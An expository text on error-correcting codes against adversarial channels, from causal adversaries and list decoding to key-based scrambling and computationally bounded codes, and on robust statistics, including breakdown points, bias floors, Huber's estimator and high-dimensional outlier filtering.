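A causal adversary knows the bits sent so far but not those still to come. A jammer beside a radio link is an example, since it learns the message only as the sender transmits it.

In *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* (2009), Langberg, Jaggi and Dey describe an attack they call wait-and-push. The adversary leaves the first part of the codeword unchanged, lists the codewords that begin the same way, and picks one as a decoy. It then pushes the rest of the transmission towards the decoy, tossing a coin to decide whether to flip each bit where the two differ. Because the decoy matches the unchanged part, the adversary can save all its flips for the end. Pushing flips about a quarter of the bits it covers, so an adversary with pn flips can push over the last 4pn positions. If the message has more than (1 − 4p)n bits, the unchanged part cannot identify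 it, and some decoys remain. The rate is therefore at most 1 − 4p.

Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, improved the attack by having the adversary spend some of its flips during the waiting period. These early flips are random, and they leave the receiver less sure of what it has seen, so more decoys survive. If the early flips use up a fraction b of the codeword's length, the adversary has (p − b)n flips left and can push over the last 4(p − b)n positions. The first part then covers a fraction a = 1 − 4(p − b) of the codeword, with random flips in a share b/a of its bits. By Shannon's theorem it can convey at most

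a × (1 − H(b/a))

message bits per transmitted bit. The adversary chooses b to make this as small as possible. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg proved in 2015 that codes exist which reach the resulting limit, so it is the exact capacity against a causal adversary.

When p is below about 0.0804, a causal adversary does best by making all its flips at random, so it can do no more harm than random noise even though it knows every bit sent so far. Above that value, the formula reduces to a straight line, about 0.879 × (1 − 4p), which reaches zero at p = 1/4. At p = 0.2, the adversary's best plan is to flip a random 8 percent of the bits in the first 29 percent of the transmission and push for the rest.

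| What the adversary sees before it decides on a flip | Rate at p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random flips, or oblivious flips against a randomised encoder) | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.119 |
| All earlier bits and the current one | 0.714 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 0 |
| The whole codeword (Gilbert-Varshamov guarantee to Salmon's upper bound) | 0.531 to 0.693 | 0.278 to 0.459 | 0.029 to 0.081 | 0 |

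At p = 0.2, a 1,000-bit message requires about 5,700 transmitted bits against a causal adversary, less than half the number needed against one that sees the whole codeword.

Knowing the current bit helps the adversary far more than knowing the earlier ones. Dey and colleagues also report that the full rate of 1 − H(p) is achievable again if the adversary's view lags behind the transmission by any fixed fraction of its length, say 1 percent. Such an adversary sees nearly everything and may know by the end exactly which message the sender chose, but it cannot tell whether flipping the current bit would move the received word towards its decoy or away from it. The adversary that saw only the current bit knew much less about the message, yet it could stop communication at p = 0.26.

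### Returning a short list

Decoy attacks work because the receiver has to name one message. In list decoding, which dates from the 1950s, the receiver may return several candidates, as long as the true message is among them. The sender then needs no more redundancy than for random flips, even if the adversary sees the whole codeword.

A count like the one in Shannon's proof shows why. Take random codewords of n bits at rate 1/2 and let the adversary flip 10 percent of the bits. The receiver lists every codeword within 0.1n flips of the received word. About 2^(0.469n) strings lie that close, so a given random codeword is on the list with probability about 2^(−0.531n), and 33 given codewords are all on it with probability about 2^(−17.52n). There are at most 2^(16.5n) ways to choose 33 codewords from the code, and 2ⁿ words that the receiver might get. Multiplying these three numbers bounds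 the probability that any list contains 33 codewords at about 2^(−0.02n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Most sufficiently long random codes therefore never produce a list of more than 32 candidates, whatever the adversary does. If the receiver had to give a single answer, no long code of rate 1/2 could withstand that many chosen flips.

In general, some codes with a rate ε below 1 − H(p) can keep the list to about 1/ε candidates. The proofs again show only that such codes exist. Nobody knows an efficient way to list-decode binary codes at the optimal rate against every pattern of flips.

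If the sender and receiver share a small secret key, the receiver can pick the right candidate from the list. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, then encodes the message and tag together. The receiver decodes the list and discards every candidate whose tag is wrong. Because the adversary doesn't know the key, it succeeds only if a false candidate happens to have a valid tag. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, a receiver with a list of 32 is misled at most about once in 30 million transmissions. Smith (2009), in *What can cryptography do for coding theory?*, notes that the key needs only on the order of log n bits, which is tiny compared with a long message.

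### Scrambling the bits

If the sender and receiver share a longer secret, they don't need list decoding, because they can turn the adversary's chosen flips into random ones. Smith describes the method, which Lipton published in 1994. The sender encodes the message with any code that corrects random flips, then shuffles the bits in a secret order and adds a secret string of random bits, the mask. The receiver removes the mask, restores the order and decodes.

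Suppose the message is 101 and the code repeats each bit three times, giving 111 000 111. The secret order is 4, 7, 1, 9, 5, 2, 8, 3, 6, so the sender transmits the fourth bit first, then the seventh, and so on. The mask is 101100101, and the sender flips the bit wherever the mask has a 1.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Codeword | 111 000 111 |
| After the shuffle | 011101110 |
| After the mask, as transmitted | 110001011 |
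| After the adversary flips the first two bits | 000001011 |
| After the receiver removes the mask | 101101110 |
| After the receiver restores the order | 111 100 011 |

The adversary flipped two neighbouring bits, but scrambling had placed one in the second group and the other in the third. The majority in each group is still correct, so the receiver recovers 101. Without scrambling, both bits would have been copies of the first message bit, and the decoded message would have changed.

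In a string this short, two flips still land in the same group a quarter of the time. That chance falls as the string gets longer, and it is exactly the same as for random flips. If the bank had scrambled its 300-bit message, the tamperer's two flips would have reversed the approval bit about once in 15,000 attempts.

The shuffle would not be enough without the mask. If the message were 100, the shuffled codeword would contain three 1s, and anyone who saw it would know that they were the copies of the first bit. The mask makes every transmitted string equally likely, whatever the message and the order, so an adversary who sees the transmission learns nothing about where the copies are. The flips are then independent of the order, and unshuffling spreads them uniformly at random.

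Scrambling doesn't lower the rate. At p = 0.1, a long message needs about 1,880 transmitted bits per 1,000 message bits, even against an adversary that sees everything sent, because the underlying code only has to correct random flips. But if the order is fully random, the key is far longer than the message. For 1,000 transmitted bits, the order takes about 8,500 bits to describe and the mask takes another 1,000. A less random order works almost as well and takes far fewer bits to describe, but the mask is still as long as the transmission.

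The sender must also use each key only once. If it sends both 101 and 001 with the same key, an adversary can add the two transmissions bit by bit. The masks cancel, leaving 1s only in the three places that hold copies of the first bit.

### Putting the secret inside the codeword

Guruswami and Smith's codes for oblivious flips don't need a shared key. The sender generates a new key for each transmission and sends it along with the message. This would be useless against an adversary that reads the codeword, but an oblivious adversary chooses its flips before the key is generated.

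Their existence proof combines list decoding with a self-checking string. The sender picks a random number r and uses a linear list-decodable code to encode the message m, r, and a check value f(r), where f is a polynomial whose coefficients come from m. In a linear code, the differences between the true candidate and the false ones on the receiver's list depend only on the error pattern, which the adversary chose before the sender picked r. A false candidate passes the check only if two different polynomials agree at r. Two different polynomials of degree 50 agree in at most 50 places, so if r is one of a trillion possible values, a false candidate has at most a 1 in 20 billion chance of passing.

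In the efficient version, the sender scrambles the encoded message using a randomly chosen order and mask that take far fewer bits to describe than fully random ones. The sender then splits this description, which serves as the key, into small blocks, protects each block with a short code that a computer can decode by trying all possibilities, and inserts the blocks at random places among the scrambled bits. The receiver tests every block to find those that hold parts of the key, reassembles the key even if some blocks are damaged or false, and uses it to unscramble the message. An adversary could destroy the key with a few flips if it knew where the key blocks were, but without that knowledge it damages roughly the same share of them as of everything else.

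### Adversaries with limited computing power

Limiting the channel's computing power, as Lipton proposed, allows a much shorter shared key. The sender and receiver share a short random seed and expand it with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose long output no feasible computation can tell from coin tosses. They use the output as the order and the mask. If a computationally limited adversary could do more harm to this transmission than to a truly random one, it could be used to tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which no feasible computation can do. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

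Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. In *Optimal Error Correction for Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert, Sudan and Wilson have the sender sign each message with a private key and encode the message and signature together. The receiver decodes a list of candidates and uses the sender's public key to find the one with a valid signature. Their binary codes have a positive rate at any error fraction below one half. Even when the error fraction is above one quarter, the decoy attack fails because the adversary can't sign a decoy.

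Even without keys, a limit on the adversary's computing power helps a receiver that accepts a list of possible messages. Guruswami and Smith gave efficient codes with rates close to 1 − H(p) against any channel that uses at most a fixed polynomial amount of computation. Their construction uses a random choice that almost always works, but nobody knows how to check whether a particular choice has worked. *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, by Shaltiel and Silbak, addressed this problem.

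Some codes use a random seed that everyone knows, including the adversary. *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes in Computationally Bounded Channels* (Blocki, Gandikota and colleagues, 2018) builds such codes. The receiver reads only a few of the transmitted bits to recover any one bit, and may report a failure instead of a value. The codes rely on a hash function, which condenses long data into a short fingerprint. Different data with the same fingerprint always exist, but with a good hash function nobody can find them. The adversary therefore has all the information it needs to find a harmful pattern, but not enough computing power to do so.

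The strongest results are in *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, June 2026), which removed the restriction that each key can protect only one transmission. Its secret-key codes reach Shannon capacity even if the adversary can have messages of its choice encoded and can see how the receiver decodes altered words it submits. The codes are built from pseudorandom codes. The keyholder can decode a pseudorandom code's codewords after errors, but they look like random bits to anyone without the key.

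In their public-key codes, the receiver holds the secret key, so anyone can send it messages. The codes reach Shannon capacity for p below one quarter when the receiver must return a single answer, and for p up to one half when it may return a list. The limit for a single answer is again one quarter because the adversary can now encode a decoy with the public key, and the receiver has no signature to check that would let it reject the decoy.

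Lu and colleagues also describe a version in which a public seed replaces all the keys. The seed is an obfuscated program with a secret key built into it. People can run the program to encode and decode, but they can't extract the key. Lu and colleagues prove this version secure only in an idealised model of obfuscation, and they call it heuristic.

### Which assumptions still stand

Oblivious codes, list decoding, tags with a shared key and scrambling with a full-length key need no unproven assumptions. The other methods depend on certain problems being hard, which nobody has proved. Most of these problems are still believed to be hard as of late 2026, but AI systems have found weaknesses that cast doubt on some forms of one of them.

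| Code | Assumption | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton's scrambling with a short seed | One-way functions exist | Stands |
| Signed messages with list decoding | One-way functions exist | Stands, but some signature schemes in use are in doubt |
| Lu and colleagues, secret-key | Pseudorandom codes exist | No known break |
| Lu and colleagues, public-key | Pseudorandom codes, and subexponential hardness of LWE, DDH, QR or DCR | Stands on LWE; DDH is in doubt on some elliptic curves |
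| Lu and colleagues, public seed | Ideal obfuscation | An idealised model, not a proven property of any program |

The public-key codes need only one of the four problems in the table to be hard. Learning with errors (LWE) involves recovering secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small error on its right-hand side. The decisional Diffie-Hellman problem (DDH) concerns powers in a finite group, often one built from an elliptic curve. Quadratic residuosity (QR) and decisional composite residuosity (DCR) involve deciding whether a number is a certain kind of power modulo a number that is hard to factor. Both are easy for anyone who can factor the modulus.

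On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the American post-quantum standards are unaffected but didn't name the systems that are affected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concludes from the agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, DDH is no longer a safe assumption on those curves, though it might survive on larger curves or in other groups. The agency still accepts RSA encryption with large keys, which depends on factoring, and Steven Bellovin infers in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the models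 have made no progress on that problem. If he is right, QR and DCR would still hold against ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break QR, DCR and DDH.

Practical systems often use structured versions of LWE, in which the equations follow an algebraic pattern that saves space. In November, Anthropic disclosed a quantum algorithm that solves some of these in quasi-polynomial time, which for very large instances is far faster than anyone had thought possible. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Lu and colleagues name plain LWE, which has no such pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured systems, and some of its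 other results strengthen the case for them.

The public-key codes, however, require subexponential security, which is stronger than ordinary hardness. It means that even an attack running for 2^(n^c) steps fails, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, where n measures the size of the problem. The algorithm in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves plain LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps for some parameter ranges. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't contradict the assumption, because ln ln n grows so slowly that the running time eventually exceeds 2^(n^c) for every fixed c below 1.

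Pseudorandom codes have a separate basis. Christ and Gunn introduced them in 2024 and derived them from the difficulty of learning parity with noise, which amounts to correcting random errors in a random linear code. Neither CIRG nor the two companies' joint statement mentions this problem.

### How much the adversary has to know

An adversary can know something about the codeword and still reduce capacity no more than random noise does. *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (Ruzomberka, Wang and Love, 2022) lets the adversary compute a summary of the codeword by any feasible method, unknown to the sender and receiver, and then take unlimited time to choose which bits to flip. If the summary has fewer than 1 − H(p) bits for every transmitted bit, the capacity for random messages is the same as if the adversary had seen nothing. At p = 0.1, a summary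 53 percent as long as the codeword gives the adversary no advantage. If the summary is longer and the code is deterministic, the adversary can usually identify the whole codeword.

Chosen errors therefore do more harm than random ones largely because the adversary knows which flips will damage a particular transmission. A secret ordering of the bits, a random choice made after the adversary has committed to its flips, or a short delay in what it sees can keep it from knowing this. The adversary can still flip as many bits as before, and the code must still correct that many, but the sender needs only as much redundancy as for random flips.

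## Averages and outliers: why more data does not remove a chosen error

A sender can choose a good code before transmitting, but a statistician usually has to work with whatever data arrive. The redundancy in a sample is just more readings of the same quantity, like the copies in a repetition code. Extra readings average out random errors, but if someone chooses the bad readings, an error of fixed size can remain however many readings there are.

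Suppose a scale's readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on an object's true weight, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, except that 5 percent of the readings are bad. At first, suppose the bad readings are random, drawn from a normal distribution with the same centre but a standard deviation of 3 grams. A single reading then has variance 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4 instead of 1, and the average of n readings has a typical error of √(1.4/n), or about 1.18/√n. It takes 140 of these readings to match the accuracy of 100 clean ones, but the error still shrinks towards zero as n grows.

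Suppose someone chooses the bad readings and makes each of them 3 grams too heavy. The average shifts by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 grams, whether there are 100 readings or a million. With 100 readings, the shift is hard to tell from ordinary sampling error, which is about 0.1 grams. With 10,000 readings, a researcher would report a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.02 grams, but the answer would be wrong by more than six times that margin.

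### The breakdown point

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad reading is enough to do this to the average of n readings, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is effectively 0 for a large sample. The median's breakdown point is one half. If 49 of 99 readings are absurdly heavy, the median is still the heaviest of the 50 good readings, but if 50 are absurdly heavy, the median is one of them.

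No estimator that follows the data can withstand corruption of half the readings. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) states this limit for translation-invariant estimators, which rise by 10 grams when every reading rises by 10 grams. If half the readings centre on one weight and half on another, either half could be the bad one, and the data give no way to tell which. A constant estimate can never break down, as *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* points out, but it is useless because it ignores the data.

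When bad readings outnumber good ones, a statistician can still produce a list of candidate means, as the receiver did in list decoding. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, explain that roughly 1/(1 − ε) candidates are enough to include one close to the true mean. The statistician can then pick the right candidate using even a single reading known to be clean, although that reading would be too noisy to estimate the mean by itself.

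The breakdown point does not measure smaller errors. A median can be wrong by a gram when far fewer than half the data are bad. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) therefore uses a δ-breakdown point, the smallest contamination fraction that can move an estimate by at least δ. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) bounds how far changing any m points in a given data set can move an estimate or its standard error. For the median, this bound can be read from the sorted data. If an adversary replaces five of 99 readings, the median can move at most from the 50th value to the 45th or the 55th.

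### Malicious and stochastic breakdown

Breakdown points describe the worst case. To ruin the median with just over half of the readings, an adversary has to put all its bad readings on the same side. If 60 percent of a large sample were wildly wrong but each bad reading was equally likely to be too heavy or too light, about 30 percent would lie on each side of the good readings, and the median would still fall among the good 40 percent.

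Huber and Ronchetti (2011), in *Robust Statistics*, distinguish malicious breakdown, where someone arranges the bad data to ruin the estimate, from stochastic breakdown, where the bad data are placed at random. The same estimator can tolerate far more bad data in the stochastic case, especially if it treats readings differently according to their position.

Suppose a data set is too large for one computer, so 101 machines each take the median of 99 readings, and a central computer takes the median of the 101 results. An adversary that knows which readings go to which machine can corrupt the final answer by putting 50 bad readings in each of 51 groups, which is just over half the readings in just over half the groups. That takes 2,550 of the 9,999 readings, or about a quarter.

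If chance places the bad readings, they rarely do serious harm, even when they make up 45 percent of all readings and are all far too heavy. Each group then has about 45 bad readings on average, and only about 16 of the 101 groups will have 50 or more, well short of the 51 groups needed to do serious harm.

*Robust Fusion Methods for Structured Big Data* (2018) studies this kind of procedure. It defines the breakdown point using outliers in the worst possible positions, but its simulations place them at random. For each setting, they split 30,000 readings into groups 5,000 times and counted how often more than half of the groups were mostly outliers.

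The central computer can turn the malicious case into the stochastic one by randomly assigning readings to machines after the adversary has acted. The adversary can still choose the bad values but can no longer concentrate them in the groups where they would do the most damage. Scrambling the bits of a codeword works for the same reason.

### The bias floor

Even below its breakdown point, an estimator cannot get arbitrarily close to the truth. Under Huber contamination, the adversary chooses only the distribution of the bad readings, which make up a share ε, but can still make some pairs of true weights produce exactly the same overall distribution of readings.

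Suppose an object's true weight is either 100 − b or 100 + b grams, and each possible weight has its own bell curve of readings. The outline that follows whichever curve is higher matches the lighter weight's curve to the left of 100 grams and the heavier weight's curve to the right. The area under each part is Φ(b), the probability that a normal reading falls below the point b standard deviations above its mean. The total area under the outline is therefore 2Φ(b), slightly more than 1.

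Only 95 percent of the readings are good, so we scale both curves and their outline to 95 percent of their height. The outline then has area 0.95 × 2Φ(b). If we choose b so that this area equals 1, the scaled outline is a probability distribution, and the adversary can make the readings follow it for either object. For the lighter object, the good readings fill the area under the lighter curve, and the adversary's 5 percent fills the gap to the right of 100 grams. For the heavier object, the gap the adversary fills is on the left.

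The readings follow the same distribution in both cases, so every estimator behaves the same way in both. But the true weights are 2b apart, so the estimator must be wrong by at least b for one of them. More data only trace the shared outline more precisely. Solving (1 − ε) × 2Φ(b) = 1 gives the bias floor:

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

For ε = 0.05, this is 0.066 standard deviations, or 0.066 grams on this scale.

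The bad readings that produce this floor do not look like outliers, so an inspector looking for implausible values would find almost nothing to remove. The bad readings are most common about 1 gram from the midpoint between the two weights, and only about one in a hundred lies more than 3 grams from it.

The median reaches the floor. Under Huber contamination, an adversary shifts the median most by putting all the bad readings on one side, for example by making them all far too heavy. The median is then t above the true weight, where 0.95 × Φ(t) = 0.5. This is the same equation as before, so t is again 0.066. *Short course on robust statistics* concludes that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias.

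On clean data, the median has a typical sampling error of about 1.25/√n, which falls to 0.066 at about 360 readings. With more readings than that, the sampling error is smaller than the 0.066 floor. The table gives typical (root mean square) errors in grams when 5 percent of the readings are bad. The random bad readings are three times as widely scattered as the good ones, and the chosen bad readings are all far too heavy.

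| Readings | Average, random bad readings | Median, random bad readings | Median, chosen bad readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.066 |

The average has no entry for chosen bad readings because its error has no upper limit.

For small ε, the floor is about 1.25ε, so it falls in proportion to the share of bad data. Reducing that share from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers the floor from 0.066 to 0.013 grams. Someone with 10,000 readings therefore gains much more from finding the procedures that produce bad ones than from taking another million.

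### When the adversary can also remove good readings

Under strong contamination, the adversary can replace the lightest 5 percent of readings with extremely heavy ones. The median then moves to the point where Φ(t) = 0.55, which is 0.126 grams too high.

This is again the best any estimator can do. The adversary can now remove readings from the true bell curve as well as add false ones beside it. If two bell curves differ in 10 percent of their area, changing 5 percent of each can make them identical. The original curves' centres are 2b apart, where 2Φ(b) − 1 = 0.10, so b is 0.126. The median's sampling error on clean data falls to 0.126 at only about 100 readings.

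*Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) gives a bound for a finite number of readings, when an adversary adds bad points to a normal sample. The probability that the median is wrong by more than t standard deviations is at most

2 exp(−2n(Φ(t) − 1/2 − ε)²)

for any t above Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). With 5,000 readings, 5 percent of them bad, the median is wrong by more than 0.2 grams less than once in 2,500 samples. As n grows, the bound improves quickly for errors above 0.126, but it never covers smaller ones.

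Recent texts use different names for the two kinds of contamination. Hopkins and colleagues write that strong contamination is "also known as Huber contamination", but that name properly belongs to Huber's milder model of 1964. At 5 percent contamination, the error floor is 0.066 in Huber's model and 0.126 under strong contamination.

Both floors depend on knowing that the good readings are normally distributed. If we know only that their standard deviation is at most 1, the floor can be much higher. Suppose a quantity is 100 in one case out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.01. An adversary that may replace slightly more than one reading in 10,000 can usually turn every 100 into 0. The data then look as they would if the quantity were always 0, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.005 either for this quantity or for one that is always 0. For normal readings with the same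 share of replacements, the floor is only about 0.00025.

In general, the floor is proportional to ε for normal data but to √ε when all we know is a limit on the standard deviation. Hopkins and colleagues explain that the normal curve has thin tails, so two normal distributions with clearly different means also differ visibly in shape, which makes it harder for an adversary to hide a change. If rare large values may be real, an adversary can delete or invent them without making the data look wrong.

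### Discarding outliers

Throwing away suspicious readings and averaging the rest can fail badly, because bad readings can inflate the standard deviation used in the usual test for suspicion, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose ten of 100 readings are all exactly 1,000 grams too heavy. They raise the average by 100 grams and the standard deviation to about 300 grams. Each bad reading is then 900 grams from the average, which is no more than three standard deviations, so a rule that rejects anything further away than that keeps all ten. Moving them further out doesn't get them rejected, because the standard deviation grows in proportion.

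The trimmed mean avoids the problem by discarding a fixed share of the readings at each end, whether or not they look suspicious, and averaging the rest. A 10 percent trimmed mean of 100 readings drops the ten heaviest and the ten lightest, so it would drop all ten bad readings in this example. Its breakdown point is 10 percent, because an eleventh absurd reading on the same side would remain in the average.

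*Introduction to robust statistics* shows why trimming limits the damage even when the good data may not be normal. The method discards a fraction 2ε of the readings at each end. The adversary controls only a fraction ε of all readings, so at least as many good readings must be discarded at each end. Few good readings lie further than a small multiple of σ/√ε from the mean, where σ is their standard deviation, so any bad reading that survives must also lie within about that distance. The surviving bad readings make up at most a fraction ε of the data and are each wrong by at most about σ/√ε, so they can shift the average by only about σ√ε. Trimming introduces an error of the same size, and random scatter adds about σ/√n.

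Trimming makes sense only when the extremes are not part of what we want to measure. Hampel gives the example of incomes, where a few very large values may account for much of the average, so an estimator that discards them estimates a different quantity. For such data, Hampel could recommend little beyond taking great care with the extreme values.

### Tukey's contaminated normal

Random errors can also make a standard method perform badly, even though they leave no bias floor. Tukey's 1960 example concerned how to measure scatter. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance between the readings and their mean. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance, without squaring. The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation in 1914, against the advice of most textbooks. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher replied that the standard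 deviation is about 12 percent more efficient for normal data, which seemed to settle the matter.

In Tukey's mixture, very little contamination reverses the result. Huber and Ronchetti report that two bad readings in 1,000, drawn from a normal distribution three times as wide, cancel the standard deviation's advantage over the mean absolute deviation. Hampel puts the exact break-even point at 0.18 percent. With 1 percent of bad readings, the mean absolute deviation is 1.44 times as efficient as the standard deviation. With 5 percent it is about twice as efficient, so using the standard deviation takes about twice as much data to reach the same relative precision.

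Because errors are squared, a reading with three times the usual error adds nine times as much to the sum of squares. The variance of that sum depends on fourth powers, where the same reading adds 81 times as much, so a few bad readings can account for most of the uncertainty in the sum.

Contamination this slight is very hard to see. In 1,000 clean normal readings, an average of between two and three lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Replacing two readings with draws from the wider distribution adds, on average, less than one more. Huber quotes Tukey's warning that in practice people should worry about "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since they would notice large departures anyway.

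### Huber's compromise

The median protects well against bad readings, but on clean normal data it needs about 157 readings to match the precision of an average of 100. In 1964 Huber looked for an estimator that would lose little precision on clean data and still have a limited variance under contamination.

Huber set this up as a game in which the statistician chooses an estimator, an adversary chooses the contaminating distribution, and the score is the estimator's variance in large samples. The contamination must be symmetric, so the adversary can make the estimate noisier but cannot push it to one side. In *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, Donoho and Montanari (2015) restate Huber's result that the smallest worst-case variance is 1/I, where I is the least Fisher information of any permitted distribution. Fisher information measures how precisely a large sample can locate the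 centre of a distribution.

The winning estimator works like a tug-of-war. Each reading pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance, up to a limit k, and the estimate rests where the pulls balance. With no limit, the balance point is the average. With a limit close to zero, every reading pulls equally hard whatever its distance, and the balance point is the median. The best k depends on the contamination fraction through the equation

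2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For ε = 0.05, k is about 1.4. A reading 10 grams away then pulls no harder than one 1.4 grams away.

The table compares the estimators at 5 percent contamination. Its second and third columns show how many readings each one needs to match the precision of an average of 100 clean readings.

| Estimator | Clean data | Worst symmetric contamination | Largest bias, one-sided Huber contamination | Breakdown point |
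|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | No number is enough | Unlimited | 0 |
| Median | 157 | 174 | 0.066 | 1/2 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.4 | 105 | 126 | 0.088 | 1/2 |
| 10 percent trimmed mean | 106 | 126 | 0.089 | 1/10 |

Huber's estimator is better than the median when the bad readings fall equally on both sides. When an adversary puts them all on one side, it is worse beyond about 150 readings, because its bias floor is a third higher and this outweighs its smaller variance. The choice therefore depends on whether the errors might share a direction. The 10 percent trimmed mean performs almost the same as Huber's estimator until the contamination reaches 10 percent, where it breaks down.

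### Bad data without an adversary

Preparing for the worst possible errors is useful even though most bad readings come from accidents, because accidental errors often share a direction. Suppose a laboratory assistant leaves a 3-gram container on the scale for 5 percent of the readings. The average is then 0.15 grams too high, just as it would be if someone had added the same errors deliberately. The median is 0.066 grams too high, which to three decimal places is the largest error that any Huber contamination at that rate could cause. A copying mistake that always adds a zero, or a faulty sensor that always reads high, can have the same effect.

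Hopkins and colleagues use a coupling argument to prove that the guarantee still holds when the assumption about the good data is slightly wrong. Suppose a statistician assumes one distribution, but the readings come from another that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its area. We can imagine drawing readings in pairs, one from each distribution, so that the two match with probability at least 1 − ε. The real sample then looks like a sample from the assumed distribution in which an adversary has replaced about a fraction ε of the readings. An estimator that tolerates every such replacement also tolerates this one, with a small allowance because the number of replacements varies by chance.

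Real measurements usually depart from the normal curve. Hampel cites an analysis by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys of nine long series of careful observations, whose errors had somewhat longer tails than normal errors. For errors like these, the average is only 80 to 93 percent efficient, and the standard deviation 40 to 83 percent. A 6 percent trimmed mean is more than about 95 percent efficient in Tukey's model at every contamination level from 0 to 10 percent. A robust method that loses about 5 percent efficiency on perfectly normal data can therefore gain more than that on ordinary data.

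The objection is stronger against estimators built to withstand as much bad data as possible. If only 1 percent of the readings are likely to be bad, the median wastes more than a third of a clean sample to guard against heavier contamination that will probably never occur. Huber thought it was as foolish to insist on a breakdown point close to 50 percent without good reason as to use a procedure with one below 5 percent.

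None of these estimators helps if the same fault affects every reading. If a scale always reads too heavy, the median and trimmed mean are as wrong as the average, and the readings agree with one another as well as they would on a good scale. Weighing the object on a second scale with a different fault would show that the two disagree, but not which is more accurate.

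## Outliers that hide in many dimensions, and whether seeing the data helps the adversary

When each data point is a single number, a few outliers can shift the average a long way only if they are far from the rest, which makes them easy to spot. When each point consists of many measurements, outliers can shift the average a long way without being farther out than the good points.

Suppose each data point records the activity of 10,000 genes in one person. The number of measurements per point is the dimension, d. In a good point, each measurement independently follows a normal curve around its true mean, with a standard deviation of 1. The point's distance from the true mean is the square root of the sum of its squared deviations. The 10,000 squared deviations average about 1, so the distance is about √10,000 = 100. Nearly every good point is between 97 and 103 away from the mean, and none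 is close to it.

Suppose an adversary controls 1 percent of the points (ε = 0.01) and puts them all in the same place, 100 from the true mean. Discarding unusually distant points won't remove them. They can also look normal on each gene, because a point that is one standard deviation too high in all 10,000 measurements is at distance 100. Yet together they shift the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1, while ordinary sampling error with a million data points is only about 0.1.

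If the same outliers lay in random directions, they would nearly cancel, and 10,000 of them among a million points would shift the average by only about 0.01. The adversary makes the shift 100 times larger just by lining them up.

Lining up the outliers also makes them detectable. Good points have a variance of 1 along any direction fixed in advance, but the variance of all the points along the outliers' direction is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or about 100. A single point far out in some direction could be a good one, since every good point is 100 from the mean along the line that joins it to the mean. But 1 percent of the points could not all be far out in the same direction by chance.

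*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why this trace is unavoidable. To shift the average by δ, outliers making up a fraction ε of the points must lie an average of δ/ε from the mean in the direction of the shift. That adds at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.01, a shift of 1 adds 100, and a shift of 0.1 adds 1. Outliers that leave the variance almost unchanged can move the average only slightly, so there is no need to find them.

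### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this fact into an algorithm called the filter:

1. Compute the average of the points and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is close to 1, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction. Choose a cutoff that many more points exceed than the normal curve allows, and remove those points.
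4. Go back to step 1 with the points that are left.

Computers can find the direction of largest variance quickly, without trying directions one by one. In the gene example, one round is enough. Along the suspicious direction, the outliers are 99 from the average and nearly all the good points are within 6, so a cutoff of 10 separates them.

A cleverer adversary would put its outliers closer in, where the filter cannot remove them without also removing some good points. The cutoff in step 3 ensures that at least two thirds of the removed points are bad. Since only 1 percent of all points are bad, the good points removed make up at most half a percent of the data, however many rounds the filter runs.

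The adversary's best remaining option is to hide outliers in the tail of the normal curve. About 1 percent of good points lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the mean on a given side, so if the adversary places 1 percent of bad points there, they are mixed with about as many good ones. In general, outliers can hide at a distance of order √log(1/ε), which shifts the average by order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of d.

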